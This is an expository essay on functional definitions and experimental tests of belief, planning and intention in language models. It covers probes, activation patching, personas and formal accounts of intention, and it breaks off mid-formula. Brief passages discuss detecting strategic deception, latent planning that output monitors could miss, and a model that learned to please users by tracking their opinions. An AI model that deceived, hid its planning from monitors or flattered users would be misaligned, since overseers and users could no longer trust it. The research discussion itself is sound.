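# Functional definitions and tests of planning, belief and intention in language models

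## Language models and functional definitions of mental terms

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and every modern chatbot is built on one. Researchers routinely use words for human mental states to describe these programs. They say that a model *plans* the rhyme at the end of a line, *believes* that Paris is the capital of France, or *intends* to mislead a user. Whether such statements are true depends on what the verbs mean when applied to a machine. One approach is to define the verbs functionally, by what a state does inside a system, leaving aside what the state is made of and whether it feels like anything. An experiment can then check whether a model has states that do those things.

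Part of the interest comes from AI safety. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that telling strategic deception apart from simpler misbehaviour requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals. It matters greatly whether a system believes that a war has broken out or has a war as its goal, to use an example from Chalmers (2025) in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set out to measure planning that never appears in a model's written output, because people monitoring that output could miss it.

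### How a language model produces text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 151,936 tokens, and that of Google's Gemma-3-27B has 262,208, according to Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*. (The 32B and 27B give the number of weights in billions. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts.)

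Each token becomes a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, and each list has 5,120 entries. A layer changes the list at every position in two steps. First, an attention step mixes in information from earlier positions, with more weight on the relevant ones. For example, in "The student chose the class because it was easy" (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*), attention lets the list at "it" pick up information about "class". A feed-forward step, usually called an MLP, then transforms each list separately. The list at one layer and one token position is called an *activation*. Qwen3-32B's activations contain about 330,000 numbers per token.

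A language model's weights stay the same from one text to the next, while its activations are new each time. Chalmers therefore concludes that a model's standing beliefs would have to be in its weights and its current judgments in its activations. A standing belief is one that a person holds even when asleep, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France.

The model turns the final activation at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "To be or not to", the highest probability might go to "be". The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. It can pick the most probable token or draw one at random, weighted by the probabilities, which is called sampling. With sampling, the same prompt can lead to different replies, so a single reply is weak evidence.

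Developers first pretrain a model, adjusting its weights until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text, often trillions of words. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Further training on sample conversations, and on replies that people have ranked, turns it into an instruction-tuned model that answers questions. The difference matters for mental terms because a base model has learned from many authors who contradict one another. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) proposes that a base model starts with no commitment to any particular set of beliefs, and that the text so far narrows down what sort of author would continue it. An instruction-tuned model has a default character, the helpful assistant, although a prompt can easily replace it with another.

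Many recent models also write out a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before the answer. Each token feeds back into the computation, so the model can solve problems that need more serial steps than a single pass through its layers allows. A chain of thought may not be a transcript of the model's reasoning, although it looks like one. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of the written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right, and that some models perform better after training on steps that make no sense.

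Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model cannot plan or believe anything because it merely predicts tokens. Pretraining rewarded next-token prediction, but this does not settle which internal processes the model developed to make its predictions. The second stage of training also rewards other things. These points give no positive reason to think that models plan. Evidence for that has to come from examining trained models.

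### What a functional definition is

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy applied mental terms to one of the simplest machines, a thermostat. It turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to it (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. A state of the device counts as the "too cold" belief because a cold room causes it and because, given the goal, it turns on the furnace. Either a bent metal strip or a microchip can implement that state.

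McCarthy held that ascribing beliefs to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and useful if it helps someone predict or repair the machine. McCarthy chose the thermostat example partly to provoke, and admitted that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat. Ascribing beliefs is most useful for systems whose structure people know only in part. Language models fit that description rather well, because people can inspect every number in them but can't say what most of the numbers do.

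For a person, the definition is longer. The belief that it will rain is a state that dark clouds or a weather forecast tends to cause. It tends to produce other beliefs, such as that the picnic is off, and leads someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. This definition follows the general pattern of functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes as identifying a mental state by its causal relations to inputs, other mental states and behaviour.

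Testing for a state also requires an *operationalisation*, which turns the concept into conditions that an experiment can check. For the thermostat, an experimenter could hold an ice cube to the sensor and see whether the furnace comes on. Such conditions usually miss part of the concept. A broken device that kept the furnace on all day would pass the ice-cube test, and the experimenter would have to warm the sensor as well to catch the fault. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question whether machines can think with the question whether a computer's replies could fool an interrogator. His test has a similar weakness. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would pass it by looking up every reply in a giant table of all possible conversations, with nothing inside it that functions as a thought. Language models are not literally lookup tables, since they produce text that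 appears nowhere in their training data, but Block's example explains why many researchers want evidence from inside the model as well as from its replies.

A functional definition of belief leaves open whether the believer is conscious. Philosophers have often found beliefs and desires easier to define by their function than pains or experiences of colour, although some hold that thoughts have a felt quality too. One can accept that a thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims at 70 while denying that it has a mind. Chalmers recommends the same approach to AI. He uses the term "generalized propositional attitudes" for states that play roughly the role of beliefs or desires, whether or not the system has a mind.

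Definitions this broad may attribute mental states to too many things. Block objected that the economy of Bolivia might satisfy some of them. This is a serious objection to functionalism as a theory of what minds are. It matters less for predicting what a model will do, but it limits what we can conclude from a positive result, because a model that believes something in the functional sense may still have no experiences at all.

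### Why one action never settles one state

Behaviourist philosophers of the mid-twentieth century hoped to define the belief that it is going to rain by behaviour alone, as a tendency to take an umbrella and put on a raincoat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of Gene, who believes it is going to rain but enjoys singing in the rain, and so goes out without an umbrella. Someone who hates getting wet might hold the same belief and also go without an umbrella, because a taxi is coming. The behaviour can also occur without the belief, as when someone takes an umbrella on a dry day to return it to a friend.

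So the action depends jointly on belief, desire and plan, and a test has to hold two of them fixed to learn about the third. To find out whether Gene expects rain, we can make sure that Gene wants to stay dry and has no taxi booked, then see whether Gene takes an umbrella. To find out whether Gene wants to stay dry, we can let Gene see the rain through the window, again with no taxi booked. If Gene can see the rain and is known to want to stay dry, cancelling the taxi will show whether Gene's plan depended on it. Psychologists who study learning in rats similarly keep the animals underweight so that they can assume the rats want the food.

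Smith and colleagues describe an "intentional triad" of beliefs, desires and actions, in which an observer who knows two can often predict the third. In the present example, a plan links the beliefs and desires to the action. With animals, an observer can usually guess the desire, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. No comparable list exists for language models. Their beliefs are also less stable than an animal's, because a change of context can alter them. In a plain conversation, their only actions are more words, so an observer has little to check the words against. The observer is often missing two parts of the triad at once. Models that run code or operate other software are somewhat better subjects, because their actions can contradict their words.

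Another difficulty is that changing one variable may change others that were meant to stay fixed. McCarthy illustrated this with a function u = f(x, y, z), where f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5. Within the theory, if x had been 2, u would have been 5. In the world, raising x to 2 might also raise y to 3, and then the prediction fails. Prompts have the same problem, since telling a model that the user is a spy may change what it treats as true or what it is trying to achieve, or may just start a piece of fiction.

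### Tools for examining activations

Researchers who work with language models have one great advantage over psychologists, which is that they can record any activation and change it.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from activations. For example, to test whether a model keeps track of grammatical number, researchers collect sentences with singular or plural subjects, record the activation at a chosen layer for each, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on sentences it was not trained on, the activations carry information about number. The probes in Ma and Rui multiply the activation by a learned matrix, add an offset and convert the result into probabilities, which is about as simple as a classifier gets. This simplicity is deliberate, because a more flexible probe might memorise the right answers without detecting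 anything in the model.

*Steering* adds a direction to the activations. Ma and Rui averaged the activations for first lines of rhyming couplets with one rhyme sound, did the same for another sound, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding 1.5 times this difference while the model writes a second line should push that line towards the other rhyme, and the output shows whether it does.

*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In one of Ma and Rui's prompt pairs, the first line ends in "silent doom" in one prompt and "silent dread" in the other. They ran the "doom" prompt but replaced the layer-10 activation at its last word with the one from the "dread" run. The model then wrote about "a creaking bed", which rhymes with "dread". The prompt still contained "doom", so the rhyme must have come from the replacement activation. Patching can also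 restore an answer that a model has stopped giving. In work that Chalmers describes, Meng and colleagues scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until a model no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activations a few at a time to find which ones brought the answer back.

*Features* are candidates for the units in which a model represents things. A single number in an activation often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers train an auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and to reconstruct the original from that list. A transcoder makes a similar list from the input to the feed-forward step and uses it to predict the step's output. Each entry in the list is a feature, which corresponds to a direction in the model's activations and, if training went well, responds to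 one concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. For the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" in Qwen3-14B before the model had written the article. On prompts of this kind, switching such features off made a correct "an" less likely. This test is an important part of the evidence, because the labels are human judgments and can make a feature seem more specific than it is.

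### Information that is present and information that is used

A language model's activations can carry information that the model never uses. Millière and Buckner distinguish two conditions that a state must meet to count as representing something. The *information condition* requires that the state reliably carry information about the thing. The *use condition* requires that this information guide what the system does next. A successful probe is evidence only for the first condition. To test the second, researchers have to intervene, for instance by erasing the information about grammatical number and checking whether the model starts to write "the keys is".

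A probe can find information at a position where the model doesn't use it. Ma and Rui trained probes on the activation at the line break between the two lines of a couplet, before the model had written any of the second line. In the largest models they tested from three families (Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B), the probes predicted the coming rhyme word much better from the line break than from the positions just after it. Replacing the activation at the line break with one from a prompt with a different rhyme switched Gemma to that rhyme in up to 63% of completions. It had almost no effect on Qwen and Llama, which changed their rhyme only when the patch was at the last word of the first line. Attention had probably carried the rhyme to the line break in all three models, but only Gemma relied on it there. The 63% comes from just five pairs of prompts, with a 95% interval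 from 48% to 78%, but even the low end of that interval is far above the effect on the other two models.

Interventions also have a weakness, because a patch shows only that a model *can* respond to information at some position. Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma-3-27B uses the rhyme there in ordinary writing or responds only when someone inserts it. This is one reason to want both kinds of evidence for the same state.

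A state that represents something should also be able to misrepresent it, and Millière and Buckner describe a way to check for this. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe decodes "plural" from the activation, and shifting the activation to "singular" corrects the verb, then it seems that the model misrepresented the subject and that this caused the error.

A state may pass all of these checks and still be a different kind of mental state from the one being tested for. A state that carries information about rain and guides the model's output accordingly could be a belief that it will rain, a wish for rain, or a supposition made for the sake of argument. Which one it is depends on how it combines with the model's other states, as in the example of Gene's umbrella.

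## Definitions of belief for a language model

Suppose a user tells a language model about a peanut allergy and, twenty messages later, asks it for a dinner menu. The model suggests nothing that contains peanuts. Whether it believes the user is allergic depends on what a belief is. Philosophers have three main accounts of belief, and a tester would look for different evidence under each.

### Three accounts of belief

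On the *representational* account, a belief is a state inside the believer with the right content and role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and keeps that belief stored in memory from then on. In the menu example, a tester would look for activations that carry information about the allergy, then erase that information and see whether the model starts to suggest satay.

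On the *dispositional* account, to believe something is to tend to act and react in a stable pattern, whatever produces the pattern. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) includes patterns of thought and feeling as well as behaviour. Someone who believes that a friend has a peanut allergy will read labels, work out that peanut sauce is unsafe too, and feel alarm when the friend reaches for a biscuit that contains peanuts. A tester would therefore vary the situation, perhaps asking the model for a snack to take on a flight or for comments on a recipe, and count how often its answers take the allergy into account. Nobody knows how to check a language model for alarm, so such a test covers only part of Schwitzgebel's account.

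On the *interpretationist* account, a system's beliefs are whatever we have to attribute to it to predict it well as a rational agent. This means we have to attribute beliefs and desires together. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, in which believing P means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. As with Gene's umbrella, a menu without peanuts is evidence of a belief about the allergy only if we know what the model wants.

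Goldstein and Lederman (2025) apply interpretationism to chatbots, an approach discussed in *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026). They propose that a chatbot tends to want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also has whatever goals the prompt sets. A tester using this approach would list a few beliefs and desires, use them to predict what the model does in new situations, and check how often the predictions are correct. One version, covered in a later section, infers a single degree of belief from many of a model's choices.

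The accounts disagree about odd cases. We might predict Ned Block's giant lookup table very well by treating it as a rational agent, although nothing inside it functions as a belief. Conversely, a model might contain an accurate record of the allergy but use it so erratically that no list of beliefs and desires predicts its menus.

We usually have to infer people's beliefs from their behaviour, and economists encourage honest answers by paying for accuracy. The experimenter asks for a number x between 0 and 1 as the person's degree of belief in a claim, then pays 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Someone whose real degree of belief is 0.7 can expect 79 cents from answering 0.7 but only 70 cents from answering 1, and no answer has a higher expected payment than the honest one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations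 in LLMs* that this doesn't work with a language model, which can't receive the payment and might not want it. They therefore recommend looking inside the model for a representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false (or with some level of confidence) and that the model uses to work out what to write.

### Four conditions for a belief representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a candidate tag found by a probe should meet before we treat it as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A candidate can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

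*Accuracy* requires that the tags be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model does well at its tasks, and a tag that is wrong half the time can't do this. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the tags be reasonable given the model's training data. That standard would suit a model deliberately trained on falsehoods better, but it is much harder to check. Accuracy isn't enough, because we can test it only on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth. A tag for "most Westerners believe this" would get almost the same score. The two tags might differ on whether humans have free will, but we can't score them on that question because its answer isn't settled. Probes trained for accuracy alone have also failed on negated sentences, as a later section describes.

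*Coherence* requires a model's degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability. A model that gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" should give 0.1 to "Paris is not in France", and no more than 0.9 to "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". It also requires the model to give the same number to different wordings of the same claim, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". A tester can check coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the degrees of belief in the two should add up to 1. However, coherence is not enough to establish belief, because a record of what is true in some imaginary world could be just as coherent as a record of the real one.

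*Uniformity* requires that the tag can be read the same way for every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. A direction in the activations that meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers would not qualify. Herrmann and Levinstein include this condition partly for our convenience. A model that tracked the truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but we couldn't train a probe on facts we know and use it to find out what the model believes about other subjects. Whether a representation counts as uniform therefore depends somewhat on our tools, and better tools could make a scattered one readable. Uniformity isn't enough by itself, since a tag for whether a sentence is in English would also work for every subject.

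*Use* requires that the model rely on the tag as one relies on a belief when it produces text. Testing this requires an intervention. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, then shifting its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the tag as a belief. But models also use many things that are not beliefs, such as the grammatical number of a subject. It is also hard to say in advance what using a belief should look like, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with more true beliefs but would write different things.

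A candidate could meet two of the conditions and fail the other two. For example, a probe might find a direction using sentences about cities. The direction classifies nearly all of them correctly, and its classifications stay consistent when a tester negates or combines the sentences, so it has accuracy and coherence. But it does no better than chance on sentences about numbers, so it lacks uniformity. It also lacks use, because shifting the model's activations along it doesn't change what the model writes, even about cities. The model probably produces this information as a by-product and does nothing with it.

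A direction might track whether the user seems to accept a claim. A model that had learned to please users might rely on it for every subject, so the direction would be uniform, and shifting it would change the output. But because it represents the user's opinion, it would be inaccurate when users are mistaken and incoherent when they contradict themselves. With well-informed users it would seem accurate and coherent too, so a careless tester could mistake it for the model's own opinion.

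### Evidence on representation and on action

To assess whether models have beliefs, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models represent the world at all and whether they are disposed to act in the stable ways that beliefs and desires require.

Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions for representation from the main philosophical theories and argue that language models meet all of them. Much of their evidence concerns Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or describing the board. Using probes on the model's activations, the researchers could identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%, so the activations carry information about the board. When the researchers edited the activations to change the contents of a square, the model's predicted moves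 changed accordingly, so this information affects its predictions. Goldstein and Levinstein also require that a model reason with its representations in recognisable ways. They point out that the researchers excluded from training all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and that the model did equally well on those games, so it can't simply have memorised them.

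Some philosophers hold that representations must also mirror the structure of what they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment by Patel and Pavlick in which GPT-3, given a few examples that matched shades of red to numerical colour codes, could then match blues to their codes. GPT-3 was trained only on text, so it had apparently learned how colours are related without seeing them. Other philosophers hold that a state represents something only if a selection process gave it the function of doing so, as evolution did for the states that help a toad catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein count training as such a process, because it favours weights that reduce prediction errors.

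This is a strong case that models represent some things, although the evidence comes from several different models, and Othello-GPT deals only with a board of 64 squares. The evidence on action is less clear. In a plain conversation a model can only write, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why a person who could only write would lack beliefs. Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run programs, provide more evidence. They break a task into parts, often write out a plan, run tests and try again when something fails. It is natural to describe this behavior in terms of what the agent believes about the code and wants to do with it.

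Goldstein and Levinstein give some reasons for doubt even here. An agent's goals come from the user's prompt, and a new session starts with no memory of the last one. Training may also have produced a patchwork of competing tendencies with no overall order. The point about prompts seems rather weak, since an employee's goals at work also come from other people, and the point about memory would lose force for agents that keep notes. The patchwork is more worrying because it would help explain why small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a model does, which they consider potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. If a model left out the peanuts when the user wrote politely but included them when the user wrote in capitals, it would be hard to say what it believed about the allergy. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the question about action is still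 open.

### Objections and graded answers

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything, because at bottom it only predicts sequences. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. Herrmann and Levinstein reject it by analogy with evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for reproducing but still led them to track the truth about some things. They accept, however, that models may have nothing that meets their four conditions.

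A sceptic can also explain how a model could write informative sentences without believing them, just as a photocopier produces informative pages without having beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that even new text from a model can inherit its meaning from human writing. One difficulty they raise for this idea is that models sometimes seem to refer to new things that no human author had in mind. Goldstein and Levinstein read them as holding that some of these outputs can mean something only if the model is a genuine speaker.

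Shanahan's objection applies to bare models and is weaker against a model inside a larger system. A coding agent that predicts the words "the file is in this folder" can open the folder, find that the file is missing and look elsewhere. Its statements then depend on the world as well as on which words tend to follow others.

Shanahan and colleagues also raised the problem of unstable behaviour, and Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. One is that each conversation may involve a separate agent, so that the agent in one conversation wants to win at chess and the agent in another wants to write a poem. The other is that the model may have a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that some of its inconsistent statements are lies. This second reply needs independent evidence of what the model believes, because otherwise one could explain away any inconsistency as a lie.

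Other critics object to the anthropomorphic vocabulary because the word "belief" brings expectations from the human case. If I believe that you are allergic to peanuts, I will probably remember it tomorrow and act on it in a shop. People who hear that a model "believes" something may expect all of this when an experimenter has tested only a small part. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-belief" instead. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Like "generalized propositional attitudes", the term avoids arguments about real minds. It doesn't fully answer the critics, though, because a quasi-belief that shows up in one situation may still be missing in the next. Reporting which conditions a state met, and how well, is more helpful.

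Belief attribution can therefore come in degrees. Schwitzgebel argues that in some in-between cases, it is not quite right either to say that a person believes something or to deny it. Language models can also be in-between cases. Some can handle a fact in the form "A is B" but fail when a question requires "B is A". We can say that such a model has some of the dispositions that normally go with believing the fact and lacks others.

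A state that only partly qualifies as a belief is different from a belief held with low confidence. A forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance has an ordinary belief about rain, held with low confidence. The model in the last example might complete "A is B" with near certainty yet only partly count as believing it. A drawback of graded attribution is that it gives no single verdict. Herrmann and Levinstein provide no formula for weighing excellent accuracy against poor use, so two researchers could agree on all the results and still disagree about whether to call the state a belief.

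### Weights, instance or persona

Before testing whether a language model's beliefs are coherent, we need to decide whether those beliefs belong to the weights or to each conversation separately. Suppose one user tells a model that a meeting is on Monday, another user tells it Tuesday, and it repeats to each what it heard. The model contradicts itself if the beliefs belong to the weights, but not if each conversation has its own set of beliefs.

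Chalmers argues that the believer is not the model itself. As Beckmann and Butlin report the argument, a model is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts to have one set of beliefs and desires. The weights could still store standing beliefs that all conversations draw on. The hardware is no better a candidate, because one conversation may move between data centres and one chip may serve many conversations at once.

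A more promising candidate is the instance, which is the weights together with one conversation, and which Beckmann and Butlin call the virtual instance. Chalmers prefers what he calls the thread, which continues even if the company switches models mid-conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think such a switch brings in a new mind. The new model can't use the old one's stored activations, so it has to compute its own from the transcript. Anything the old model had represented but not yet written, such as the rhyme for the next line, may come out differently.

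The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that there is any lasting believer, because little besides the transcript connects one step of the computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin answer that attention carries much more information between steps. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction after 100 tokens draws on 64,000 links (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for each of the 100 earlier positions), and each link carries 128 numbers. But they also explain that the same model can rebuild almost exactly the same activations from the transcript. It is therefore unclear how much the links add to what the transcript and the weights already determine.

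The persona is a candidate for what holds the beliefs because an instance can change character partway through a conversation. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B more and more about its own experience until it left its usual assistant persona and said that it was conscious. Chalmers calls this kind of character Aura. Beckmann and Butlin took an Aura conversation and, without changing the text, shifted the stored activations for the model's earlier replies by about 15% towards the assistant persona. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a language model every time. On 12 other questions, the edit lowered the average score for Aura-like answers from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. Because the text was identical, the stored activations must have helped to keep the persona going, at least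 in this model.

Beckmann and Butlin describe two ways in which a persona could be the believer. On the *instance-persona view*, each stretch of conversation with a single persona has its own mind. On the *model-persona view*, a model has one mind for each persona, so all its conversations as a persona called Aura, for example, would involve the same mind. Both views have the advantage that a persona's values and traits are fairly consistent, while an instance's may not be.

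Each view also has a drawback. When an instance changes persona, the new persona still has access to everything from earlier in the conversation, including the peanut allergy. This makes it look like one believer whose character has changed, which is how people usually think of Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain. The model-persona view avoids this problem, but it implies that if both users were talking to Aura, a single mind believes that the meeting is on Monday and also that it is on Tuesday.

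The model-persona view also requires personas to have real boundaries, and there is little evidence that they do. Lu and colleagues prompted models to play 275 roles and found that four directions in the activations of Gemma 2 27B accounted for 70% of the variation among them, while in Llama 3.3 70B it took 19. This suggests that personas vary in an orderly way, but they could still blend into one another. Evidence about how models represent truth would bear more directly on belief. In one study that Beckmann and Butlin cite, a model's representation of truth changed with its persona, while in another, discussed in a later section, it changed little during convincing role-play. Beckmann and Butlin don't claim to have settled the matter. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes experiments with six possible boundaries for an AI's self, including the weights, the instance, the character and a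 whole lineage of models.

If a tester attributes every contradiction to a new believer, no believer can fail the coherence condition. Goldstein and Lederman therefore look for entities whose behaviour a simple, coherent set of beliefs and desires can predict, and divide the system no more finely than necessary. The right choice of entity may also depend on the belief. The instance seems the natural choice for the allergy, because that information exists only in one conversation. For the capital of France, it would make more sense to compare many conversations with the same persona.

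## Definitions of intention for a language model

A model's belief about a peanut allergy explains the menu it writes only if the model also intends something, such as to keep the user safe. In an interview about language models on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast (*Iwan Williams*), the philosopher Iwan Williams uses an example to illustrate the difference between beliefs and intentions. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge should drop the belief on finding the fridge empty, whereas someone who intends to put beer there should go and buy some.

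Researchers use "intention" in different ways. Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, applies it to a model's entire internal state before it produces words. Every language model has intentions in that sense, so no experiment could show that one lacks them. Most philosophers mean something narrower, either a plan for the future or the purpose with which someone acts.

### Intentions as parts of plans

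The philosopher Michael Bratman described intentions by their effects on an agent's later thinking. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) used this account to design an artificial agent in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. They reasoned that thinking takes time, during which the world may change. An agent that worked out the best thing to do from scratch at every moment would never keep up with these changes. Plans reduce how much an agent has to think.

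Suppose an agent decides to read a certain book today. It then has to work out how to get the book, such as by borrowing it from the library or buying it. It can work on that problem and stop comparing other ways to spend the day. Intentions also filter out incompatible options. If the agent plans to spend all its cash at lunch, it can't also plan to pay cash for the book, though it could still use a credit card. The agent also has to monitor its plans as its beliefs change. If the bookshop turns out to be closed, the agent tries the library.

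Plans save an agent thinking only if they are fairly stable. Bratman and colleagues gave their agent a filter that discards options that conflict with its plans, and an override that lets it reconsider a plan when certain problems or opportunities arise. The override has to be sensitive enough to respond to important changes without making the agent reconsider at every surprise, which would cancel the thinking saved by planning.

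Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) turned this into a formal definition. The choice is a goal, and the commitment is a limit on when the agent may drop it. An agent has a *persistent goal* if it wants something to become true, believes that it isn't true yet, and will keep the goal until it believes either that it has succeeded or that it never will. An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done the action and having believed just beforehand that it was about to do it. The belief condition rules out doing the action by accident. A weaker form of commitment allows other specified reasons for giving up, so someone who intends to buy a book for a friend may drop the intention on learning that the friend already owns it.

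### Why belief-desire-intention programs don't help to find intentions

Bratman and colleagues designed an agent with a belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture. It has separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions, so anyone can find out what the program intends by looking in the intention store.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, gave a logic for agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. They represent an agent's beliefs by a set of possible worlds, each of which branches into the futures the agent could choose. The agent's goals select some of these branches, and its intentions select the branches it has committed to pursuing. The agent intends something if it is true in every world that its intentions select. Rao and Georgeff treat intention as primitive rather than defining it in terms of belief and desire. Their logic can be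 used to work out what follows from an agent's intentions, but someone has to specify those intentions first.

Nobody can specify the logic's sets of possible worlds for a trained network. Some of the network's activations may well encode intentions, but no programmer labelled them, and the logic doesn't connect its sets of worlds to activations or text. Cohen and Levesque's definition is a little more useful because it defines intention in terms of beliefs and goals, but a tester would still have to find those.

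Bratman's roles are more helpful because they predict what an agent will do when its plan succeeds, when it fails, and when a tempting alternative appears.

### Acting in order to cause an outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define the intention *with which* an agent acts. For example, Alice waters her plants with the intention of making them grow, so she would have no reason to water them if they were certain to grow anyway. In the simplest version of the definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome *o* by doing *a* if some other action *a′* would have been at least as good for the agent, had *a′* been certain to cause *o*.

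In one example from Ward and colleagues, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy a neighbour's car. They give no numbers, but to make the comparison easy to check, suppose Bob values the payment at 10 and starting the fire at −2, and doesn't care about the car.

| Outcome guaranteed even without a fire | Value to Bob of burning the garage | Value to Bob of leaving it alone |
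|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 |
| The insurance payment | 8 | 10 |
| The loss of the car | 8 | 0 |

If Bob were guaranteed the payment, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the payment. He would still have a reason to start it if the car were certain to be lost, so losing the car is a side effect. This is true even if Bob feels sorry about the car. If its loss is worth −1 to him and the car is doomed anyway, burning the garage is worth 7 and leaving it alone is worth −1, so he still has a reason to burn it.

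The simple definition fails when an agent has several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. Each benefit is worth 4 to her and the gift costs 6, so giving has a net value of 6 and keeping the money is worth 0. If Alice were certain to get one of the benefits anyway, keeping the money would be worth 4, and she would still give. The simple definition therefore implies that she intended none of the three.

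Ward and colleagues fix this by guaranteeing sets of outcomes. An outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a set that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative at least as good, and no smaller part of the set would be enough. Any two of Alice's benefits form such a set, because with two guaranteed, keeping the money is worth 8 and giving it is worth 6. Every benefit belongs to some pair, so Alice intends each of them. The gift also signs her up for a newsletter, but she doesn't intend that, because any pair of benefits that is enough with the newsletter is also enough without it.

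This rule can also exclude an outcome that the agent welcomes. Suppose Bob dislikes the neighbour and values the loss of the car at 1. Burning the garage is now worth 9, but leaving it alone is still worth 10 if the payment is guaranteed. Guaranteeing the payment is enough to stop him from burning the garage, so Bob doesn't intend to destroy the car, although he is pleased about it. If Bob valued the loss at 3, burning the garage would be worth 11, guaranteeing the payment would no longer be enough, and Bob would intend both outcomes. That seems reasonable, because he would then start the fire even if the payment were coming anyway. But under this rule, an agent can have a real motive for causing an outcome without intending it, if the motive is too weak.

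The last refinement accounts for chance. Ward and colleagues imagine a spy who sends signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west. If the mines are in the east, the spy intends to send the submarines east. Sometimes the signal doesn't arrive, and the submarines pick a direction at random and happen to hit the mines. The spy wanted this but didn't intentionally cause it. The final definition therefore specifies the *settings* in which to guarantee an outcome. A setting is one complete way for the chance events to turn out, and the list of settings must also be as short as possible. When the signal is lost, the spy's choice doesn't affect the submarines, so a guarantee would change nothing and the list omits that setting.

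### The general condition

Ward and colleagues state the full definition for a *structural causal influence model*. This is a diagram of variables, with arrows from each variable to those it directly affects, together with rules for how each variable responds and probabilities for the chance events. One variable is the agent's decision. Others, called utility variables, measure how well things go for the agent. The agent follows a policy, which is a rule giving a decision for everything it might observe. The central condition is this inequality:

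E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π′[ΣU(Y_π | W)]

- π is the policy that the agent follows, and π′ is an alternative from a reference set of policies that it could have followed.
- U is a utility variable, and ΣU is the sum of all of them.
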